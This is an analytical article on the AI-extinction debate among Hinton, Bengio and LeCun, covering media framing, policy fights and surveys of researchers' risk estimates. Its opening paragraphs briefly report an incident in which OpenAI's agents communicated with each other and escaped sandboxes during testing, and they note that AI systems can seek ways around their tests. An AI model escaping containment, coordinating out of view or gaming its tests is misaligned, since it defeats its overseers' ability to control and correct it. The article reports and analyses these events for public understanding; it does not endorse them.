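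The comparison is reasonable for most of what can go wrong with AI, and it explains why the July incident doesn't alarm him. A system failed, the damage was limited, and OpenAI responded by delaying training, tightening its sandboxes and monitoring its models more closely. Aviation improved in much the same way, by studying crashes. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. But the extinction argument is about a failure that would leave nobody to investigate, so engineers can't approach it by trial and error. AI systems, unlike engines, can also look for ways around their tests.

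Gradual progress helps only if people notice what is happening and act on it. The first message between OpenAI's agents dates from 12 May, more than two months before the company connected them to the attack.

LeCun's comparison also assumes competent engineers. In 2023 he was confident that people were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. BOOM's *‘Preposterously Ridiculous’* reports that he told the BBC "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". In 2026 he said that leading laboratories had built terrible sandboxes and didn't understand security. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI was still testing when its models escaped, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. Cappos adds that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. The Foundation for American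 Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are unavoidable in complex, tightly connected systems, however careful people are. If that applies here, "totally preventable" is too optimistic.

### Meta, AMI Labs and open models

LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and New York University in 2003, according to 20VC's *Yann LeCun on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Dominate Humanity* (2023). In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, as the founding director of its AI research laboratory, while remaining a professor. He later became Meta's chief AI scientist and a vice president. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models for industry. He is its executive chairman.

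Both jobs gave him a stake in the argument. In 2023 Meta was giving away advanced models. One had leaked, and two US senators had just questioned whether Meta had released it irresponsibly. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing for the largest models. LeCun said that companies backing such rules wanted to suppress open-source competitors. Kahn told his readers that it was "probably no coincidence" that Meta was in the open-source camp, while ABC gave only LeCun's job title.

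LeCun told Axios to ignore chief executives because they gain from making their own products sound powerful. By the same standard, he has an interest in saying that language models are limited, because he chairs AMI Labs, which sells an alternative to them. That interest doesn't explain where his view came from, because he already held it at Meta. The view was slightly inconvenient for Meta, which had a whole group working on better language models.

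LeCun has remained committed to open models since leaving Meta. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that when the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, he compared this to banning the printing press. On 22 November he wrote on X that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had exaggerated dangers ever since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so that governments would outlaw open models "and he would stay in control". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic denies ever seeking such a ban.

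LeCun has a point about GPT-2. In February 2019, when Amodei was a research executive at OpenAI, the company published only a reduced version and said the full one might flood the internet with deceptive text. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese account of the quarrel, cites a later test by Cornell researchers. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version about half its size, so the last stage of holding back the full model had achieved very little. But that warning was about fake news, and one exaggerated warning in 2019 is weak evidence about much stronger systems in 2026. LeCun was reacting to a video from July 2023, in which Amodei told the Senate that a company can no longer monitor or withdraw a model once it releases it openly, which is true whatever his motives were.

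### Why reporters call him

The main reason is probably that LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. A reporter who quotes either of them on extinction needs an opposing voice of equal standing. Forlini makes the contrast in her second sentence, calling LeCun the only one of the three "godfathers" who isn't deeply concerned. Other prominent people are at least as dismissive. Ten days before Forlini's interview, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the chance of AI doomsday at zero. But Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, so readers may suspect a financial motive.

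LeCun is also quotable and easy to find. "Preposterously ridiculous", "complete B.S." and "deluded" fit in a headline and need no explanation, unlike his account of world models. He spoke at Meta's press events, still appears at trade fairs and conferences, and posts on X, where reporters can quote him without calling him. These reasons are inferences from the coverage, since nobody seems to have asked the reporters, but they match what journalists told the Oxford and Canadian researchers about their other sources.

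The short quotations leave out important context. Readers of the October headlines learned that LeCun thinks Amodei is deluded, but they probably missed the far more important point that LeCun considers software an exception to his claims about AI's limits.

### Other kinds of skeptic

LeCun believes that machines will become more intelligent than people, and he has spent years trying to bring that about. He told the BBC that it would happen, but not for many years, in the same interview in which he used the phrase "preposterously ridiculous". He is a poor representative of the many other skeptics who reject the idea that machines will surpass people.

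Michael I. Jordan, a founder of modern machine learning, is the clearest example. He called the word "superintelligence" science fiction in an interview with the French newspaper *Libération*, translated as Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Eight days later, in Seoul, LeCun used the same expression for an AI takeover. Jordan objects even to "artificial intelligence" as a name for the field, and prefers to study the technology as part of an economy.

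The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but were still tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they present this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. In their account, safety comes from institutions and from the slow, difficult work of putting a technology to use (Austin ML Journal Club, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025), so it doesn't depend on whether anyone builds LeCun's world models.

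Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute and argued on LeCun's side in the Munk Debate, has a more philosophical doubt. The extinction argument depends on a machine that is brilliant at achieving goals but hopeless at understanding what people meant by them. Mitchell has questioned whether this idea is coherent, because in the only intelligent creatures we know, goals and values are bound up with everything else they understand. LeCun assumes the opposite in his design, where the goal and the limits are separate parts that engineers can attach to a planner. If Mitchell is right, both LeCun and the people he argues with are probably wrong about how a superhuman machine would work.

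Gary Marcus shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. He signed the pause letter and told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI needed regulation, because unreliable systems can do great harm without being intelligent. LeCun told the BBC the following month that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a mistake. Researchers who focus on AI's present harms, such as Meredith Whittaker, whom Heaven quoted alongside LeCun in 2023, dismiss extinction fears partly because those fears distract from what companies like Meta are already doing.

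When the press uses LeCun to represent all of these skeptics, readers may think that doubting extinction risk means trusting AI companies and opposing regulation. They may also think that the skeptics' case depends on his forecasts. He wrongly predicted that language models would soon disappear, but the arguments made by Jordan, Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor don't depend on that prediction.

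## How did the disagreement among the three come to stand for the whole debate?

On the day the extinction statement came out, reporters noted how many of the three had signed it. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio as two of the three Turing Award winners and added in parentheses that LeCun "had not signed as of Tuesday". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* began its list of signers with "two of the three so-called 'Godfathers of AI'".

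Over the next sixteen months, the split appeared in public three more times, in a Toronto debate about extinction and in two disputes that were not about extinction, a quarrel on social media and a fight over a California bill.

### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which two pairs of speakers argue over a motion and the audience votes before and after. On 22 June 2023, at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell. Hinton didn't take part, but the event listing, Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduced Bengio by citing the award he had won "with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun".

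The motion gave no date or probability, which made it easier for Bengio and Tegmark to argue for it. They had only to persuade the audience that machines might surpass people, that some people would misuse them, and that nobody knew how to keep them under control. Mitchell answered that AI posed no such threat in the near future, and that worrying about one distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. These positions are compatible, so a listener who put the danger at 5% over fifty years could agree with both sides and be unsure how to vote.

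LeCun repeated the reassurance he had given the BBC earlier that month. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes him as saying, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." That is a prediction about companies and governments more than about machines, so someone could be convinced by everything he said about the technology and still doubt the prediction.

The pairing also hid a disagreement between LeCun and his debate partner, Mitchell, who doubts that goals can be separated from intelligence in the way his design requires. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) presented the debate as a contest between "proponents of AI", who expect it to boost productivity and creativity, and people very concerned about its rapid and unregulated development. Mitchell fits neither description, since she has spent years arguing that AI is less capable than its promoters say.

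At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions by the closing vote, while the technology blog Global Nerdy reported that the side against the motion won by gaining 4%. These figures conflict unless one was rounded or some people voted only once. Either way, the final result was about 64% for the motion and 36% against.

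The debate goes to whichever side gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won although the audience still disagreed with them by nearly two to one. A headline could truthfully announce victory for either pair. The one that Munk Debates reposted, from the Canadian news site The Hub, began with the majority and ended with the few who had switched. A shift of three or four points among people who chose to attend a debate on AI is too small to be much evidence of which pair had the better argument.

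### Whom do the warnings serve?

The next clash was over the effect of the warnings. In October 2023 a position paper with Hinton and Bengio as its first authors warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Its other authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety, so politicians were paying attention.

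On 29 October, LeCun wrote in a reply to Tegmark on X that the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He said they were attempting "regulatory capture", which means getting rules written to suit the companies those rules are supposed to restrain. DailyAI reported that he also said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, though he did not accuse the scientists of taking part in the lobbying.

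LeCun warned that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet", with serious consequences for democracy. Futurism called this a pertinent point and presented it as a warning about "a far bigger threat" than runaway machines. The usual label of skeptic fits him badly here, because he too was predicting a catastrophe and asking people to prevent it.

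Two days later Hinton answered a similar charge from Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team. Hinton offered himself as a counterexample, saying he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks technology companies invented the fear, although it simplifies his departure, for which he had given several reasons. It doesn't answer LeCun, because a company that wants to keep out competitors may find a sincere warning from an independent scientist even more useful than one from its own chief executive.

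If LeCun was right about the lobbying and right that the warnings helped it, that would be a reason to look closely at the proposed rules and at who would benefit from them. It wouldn't be evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape human control. Meta's interest in open models doesn't settle that question either.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, keep the ability to shut down any copy they controlled, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued if a model caused a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from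 a cyberattack on infrastructure.

Hinton and Bengio supported the bill in a letter to California's leaders that August, signed with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who also considered it the bare minimum. LeCun campaigned against it. He argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI, not research and development, and that nobody would release models openly if they could be held responsible for how others used them.

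The dispute over SB 1047 followed neatly from the Toronto debate, with the same laureates on the same sides, but people could support the bill without believing in extinction risk or oppose it without thinking AI was safe. The harms it covered included a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage, a disaster of fairly ordinary size that a system could cause without seeking power or being smarter than anyone. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press sometimes calls the "godmother of AI", opposed the bill because she expected it to hurt university researchers and small developers.

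The companies' positions on the bill don't fit the story of alarmed and calm godfathers. Google and Meta opposed it, and so did OpenAI, though Altman had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic decided, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it.

This is some evidence against LeCun's theory of the previous autumn that large companies wanted frightening predictions to bring in regulation that would protect them. Most of those companies fought this regulation, even though the famous scientists supported it. LeCun could answer that the companies wanted a different kind. A federal license that small competitors can't get would protect an established company, while the threat of a lawsuit would mainly cost it money. OpenAI said that it preferred federal rules. This narrower version of his theory could still be true, but it applies only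 to particular proposals and is no longer a general reason to distrust warnings.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, an issue neither side had argued about in the Munk Debate.

### Five questions inside one disagreement

The three men disagree about several things that the public disputes ran together. The table separates them, using views they have expressed since 2023.

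| Question | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will human-level AI come? | In 2024, gave a 50% chance that machines would be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | In 2023, 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | In 2023, not for many years | All three expect it |
| Do language models lead there? | Thinks they already understand what they say | Was surprised by how far the existing method went | No; machines need world models | Little agreement |
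| Would such systems seek power? | Yes, because control helps with almost any goal | Yes, if they have goals that don't strictly include human well-being | No, unless someone designs them badly | Design matters |
| Is open release safe? | Not for the most powerful models | Usually, but not once a model is dangerous enough | Yes, and it prevents a few companies from taking control | Bengio shares LeCun's worry about concentrated power |
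| What should governments do? | Make companies prove that a product is safe before they sell it | Called for a pause in 2023; wants oversight of the most advanced models | Regulate products and leave research alone | Products need some rules |

The gap on timing is smaller than the headlines suggest, since "not for many years" and "5 to 20 years" could describe the same date. The question about power matters most to the extinction argument. How soon the machine arrives makes little difference if LeCun is right that engineers can build dependable limits into it, and if he's wrong, an extra decade is useful mainly as time to find another solution.

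Hinton and Bengio also disagree with each other. They split over the pause letter, and Hinton hopes for a machine whose main concern is our well-being, while Bengio hopes for one with no goals at all. In one respect Bengio is closer to LeCun, since both think the solution is to stop building agents the way companies build them now.

Even if each of these five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 ways to answer them all, and a two-sided debate can represent only two. It leaves out people who think superintelligence is near but controllable, and people who doubt the risk of extinction but still want strict regulation, which is roughly Gary Marcus's position.

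The two-sided format also makes it hard to see when someone has been partly wrong. LeCun's forecast that developers would soon abandon language models, which concerns the second question, was wrong. His claim that machines have no natural urge to dominate concerns the third and must be judged separately. Readers who know him only as "the skeptic" can't tell which news should change their minds about him, or by how much.

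### Autumn 2026: an insider takes the leading role

In September 2026 extinction coverage came to center on someone outside the three, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On the 8th he announced on X that he had resigned, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade. The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026).

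Unlike Hinton, Coxon gave up something valuable, which fits the repentant-creator narrative. He told Axios he had left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from making the company sound powerful. He was also closer to a whistleblower, since he said executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

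His central claim was about what other people believe, and several of them confirmed it within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior people were generally more worried. In July, about 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is arguably better evidence of opinion inside the companies than one resignation, but it has no single person for a story to focus on.

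Headlines turned a report of what people believed into a forecast. Gura's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026) kept the date but left out who held the belief. The summary of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) included a comparison with *The Terminator*. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), about his interview with Anderson Cooper, said he thought we don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". Coxon had not explained what anyone was supposed to do about the risk, and Forlini (2026) asked that question in the headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*.

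Hinton vouched for an Anthropic employee's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade. When BBC *Newsnight* asked him about it, he said, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," and added, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes both sentences, but its summary states that Hinton told the BBC the probability is over 10%. Within two days, the employee's figure was being attributed to Hinton.

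### Marcus's criticism

Marcus objected to the coverage on 10 September. He considered Coxon a good witness to what people at the two companies think, and defended him against false stories about his career. But he called Coxon "the media darling of the moment" and complained that the press rarely separates what such a person is in a position to know from what lies outside his expertise. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says there is little reason to think that people at AI companies understand how the world works beyond their technical field.

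Marcus argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every human being. He treats this as a question about how wars work, and says he has never seen anyone from that camp address it with sophistication. He found the attempt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, weak and unconvincing.

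The distinction between witness and expert is the most useful point anyone made about the episode, and it applies equally to Hinton. The challenge to explain how AI would kill everyone is also fair, since extinction is a much stronger claim than catastrophe. But "never" is too strong, because Bengio's essays at least sketch an answer, in which a machine uses engineered viruses that can't infect it. Marcus could fairly call the sketch thin, but a reader deciding whether to worry may not care much whether an epidemic would kill everyone or only most people.

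Marcus also thinks a decade of talk about doom has made AI companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" whenever somebody says AI will kill us all. He says doomers are good at getting publicity, and one of his examples is the pause letter, which he signed himself.

### Hinton and Huang

Jensen Huang of Nvidia had been attacking the warnings for some days before he addressed Hinton's. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. On 23 September, the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026), and added that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

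Hinton's forecasting record is mixed. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would soon do better, but hospitals still need them. He also says he expected machines to take decades longer to rival people than they have. He predicted one change too early and the other too late, so we can't tell from his record which way to correct his current guess.

Huang was right that the 10% isn't based on research. Hinton had said so himself in August, when he told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess". It's also unclear what the number measures. Scribner describes it as the chance of "societal collapse", while Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. But Huang published no calculation for his own figure either. Hong reported it as 0%, which needs more support than 10% because it leaves no room for error.

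Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview on 13 October that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison explains why a 10% risk would be alarming if it were true, which Huang hadn't disputed, but not where the 10% comes from. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, states in its headline that the probability of AI exterminating humanity "is 10% to 20%", although Hinton says in the article that he is not making a prediction.

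Huang and Hinton were addressing different points, and they disagreed less about what laboratories should do. In the same podcast Huang said that laboratories that lack control of their systems should not release them. He also said the predictions were "hurtful", because frightened young people might skip college. On 1 December 凤凰网 carried Hinton's answer to this kind of complaint, which was that researchers who believe AI threatens human survival and keep quiet about it are the irresponsible ones. Both men can be right about the effects of speaking out, since a true warning may also scare people out of going to college.

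### LeCun and Amodei

LeCun's main opponent by then was Amodei, one of the three executives he had named in 2023. That year he had complained that fear of AI helped large companies get the rules they wanted. In October 2026 he complained to Forlini instead that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", bad for the public and for the industry. The two complaints can both be true if fear wins over regulators but puts off customers. They are harder to reconcile with the view of Marcus, another critic of these companies, who thinks the same talk brings in money. Neither LeCun nor Marcus offers figures.

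LeCun also said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. Hinton and Bengio had little part in this dispute. The old dispute among the laureates had become two disputes with executives, one between an alarmed scientist and a calm executive, and the other between a calm scientist and an alarmed executive.

On 13 October, the day Hinton replied to Huang, he and Bengio signed a letter in which about 400 scientists called for a new international organization to decide how securely developers must contain models capable of hacking, and to log any failures. Twelve days earlier, LeCun had blamed the summer's incidents on badly built sandboxes. A standard for sandboxes is an obvious remedy for that fault. He may well object to an international body, given his views on governments and research, but that would be a disagreement about who should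 enforce good engineering.

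## Do the three reflect what AI researchers think?

In 2023, the largest survey to ask AI researchers about this risk found that the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5%. That is below Hinton's and Bengio's estimates and far above LeCun's. Although two of the three godfathers fear extinction, the survey doesn't show that about two-thirds of researchers do. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey since, so any account of what the field thinks after the events of 2026 is mostly guesswork.

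### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses responded, or 15%. AI Impacts offered respondents $50 each. It described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply.

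Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. In the basic version, respondents estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version included a specific cause, and the third included a time limit.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
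|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the data and found that the middle 90% of answers to the basic question ranged from 0% to 70%, so neither the mean nor the median describes an opinion that researchers share.

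A fourth question asked nearly all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for that outcome was again 5%. Across the four questions, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Yet 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes 5% or more.

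AI Impacts had asked a smaller group the same questions in 2022. ChatGPT, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came between the two surveys. Researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median answer to the basic extinction question stayed at 5%, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. On the fourth question, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Only 149 people answered the basic question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a small change, but there is no sign that the warnings that transformed press coverage had much effect on the field.

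### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. It promised the results "soon" in its methods *FAQ*, but none appear to be public, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark in November 2026. The newer surveys use different questions.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) is the largest survey, published in March 2026 with responses from June and July 2024. It covers 4,260 researchers, who were asked to name in their own words the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Other categories, such as alignment and control (4.0%), could include the same fear, but adding every category that plausibly belongs brings the total to at most 12%.

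This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos, which are certain to appear and have already done harm. The 3.4% is good evidence that the press gives extinction more prominence than most researchers would, but it is very little evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is.

The response rate is also disputed. O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts, which is defending its own survey, says 4%, counting only the answers in the final analysis. Both figures are based on the same 99,516 invitations.

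*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, about 10% of those contacted. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, since a danger can deserve serious research and still be exaggerated, but someone who does so does not clearly fit either side of a debate between Bengio and LeCun.

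The most recent estimates come from a standing panel called LEAP, whose experts were surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their median estimate of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, so these are not estimates of extinction. The panel is also not a sample of AI researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counted 63 computer scientists among 277 experts, and the rest came from industry, economics and policy institutes.

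*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a still looser definition. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. A reporter could mistake this result for agreement with Hinton's 10%.

Researchers' opinions barely changed from 2022 to 2023. We don't know how they have changed since, though there are hints of more concern. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that by spring 2026 the LEAP experts had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months, though a large impact could be a good one. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some very high estimates from individuals. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google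 DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak, so we can't infer from them what their quieter colleagues think.

### The field on the other questions

On the narrower questions that divide the three laureates, researchers don't line up behind any one of them.

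Most AI researchers shared LeCun's doubts about language models, at least until recently. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods could produce it. Most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey also wanted advanced models to be open source, as LeCun does.

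Researchers were divided on whether machines would seek power. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent thought only one, taking actions to attain power, was less likely than not. But 82.3% thought some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, a large part of what worries Bengio. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge on their own in advanced systems.

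In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. They were much less united about Bengio's pause or anything like it. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current pace.

### Who answers, and what do they mean?

The obvious weakness of the 2023 survey is that 85% of the people contacted didn't respond. Half of those who did respond put the chance of extinction or something like it at 5% or more, so strictly the survey shows only that about 7% of the people contacted hold that view. Any broader conclusion depends on the people who didn't respond having roughly similar views.

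In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. She also guessed that it attracted junior people, who get less email, and people keen to be heard. A similar survey from 2019 gives some support to her guess about junior people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports that survey, found that respondents had lower citation scores and were more likely to be academics than those who ignored the invitation.

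Self-selection can distort answers to this question. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version, the mean answer was 50.5% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The wording and the later date may explain part of the difference, but the main reason is probably that people who attend such an event are already interested in the subject.

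AI Impacts looked separately at respondents to its survey who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate was still 5%, which makes it very unlikely that committed worriers produced the result. People who find the subject silly could still have skewed the result by staying away. AI Impacts answers that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. But at least one prominent skeptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part.

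Dietterich complained that many questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume machines would eventually outperform people at everything. He is right about the fourth question, but the three about extinction don't require that assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey didn't describe how extinction would happen.

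The answers provide stronger evidence of a framing problem. The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI in general but 10% for extinction from losing control of AI, which can't be more likely because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably held much the same views, and naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The medians are therefore at best a rough indication of what researchers believe.

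The effect was even larger in a different study, where college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when researchers first gave them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents were confused in this way, because somebody who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1% instead of 5%. This seems right for people who work with probabilities, but nobody has run the test on them.

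Respondents were also estimating more than the risk of extinction. AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include any effective end of humanity, even one with survivors. It admits that "risk of extinction" can be misleading shorthand for this, and that some respondents wrote in about other outcomes. The headlines of January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity and left out disempowerment.

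Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher answers to the extinction questions, with a median of 9% against 5% for the others. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of the group that had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of the others. That contradicts another of their tables, where the first group's median for the same outcome is 5%, so it is safer to ignore this comparison.

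Field tested his respondents' knowledge directly and found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and survival help with almost any goal. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such terms, which is a fair reason to doubt some confident dismissals of the risk. But knowing the vocabulary is partly a sign of belonging to the AI safety community, and Field recruited some respondents from a fellowship in that community, so his result can't show that learning the argument would persuade people who don't know it.

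### What a panel of three can show

Despite their faults, we can learn much more from these surveys than from a count of the laureates. Suppose a share p of researchers is alarmed and a reporter picks three at random. The chance that the first two are alarmed and the third is calm is p × p × (1 − p). The calm one could also come first or second, so the chance that exactly two of the three are alarmed is 3p²(1 − p).

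If 40% of the field is alarmed, the probability of drawing this panel is 0.29. If 80% is alarmed, it is 0.38, and it is about the same if the field is evenly split. The panel therefore does little to distinguish a field with a calm majority from one that is overwhelmingly alarmed. Someone who began by thinking the 40% and 80% fields equally likely should, after seeing the panel, give the 80% field a probability of only 57%. The panel would be surprising only if almost everyone or almost no one were alarmed.

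Even this weak inference is valid only if the three were chosen at random, and they were not. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are old colleagues who shared a prize. A random sample of 100 researchers would easily distinguish the 40% field from the 80% one, but adding more of the laureates' famous friends to the three would not.

### A fair sentence for a news story

A reporter with room for two sentences could write: "In a 2023 survey, about half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or more, but answers varied widely and only 15% of those invited took part. In a separate 2024 survey, few researchers named this as their main worry about AI."

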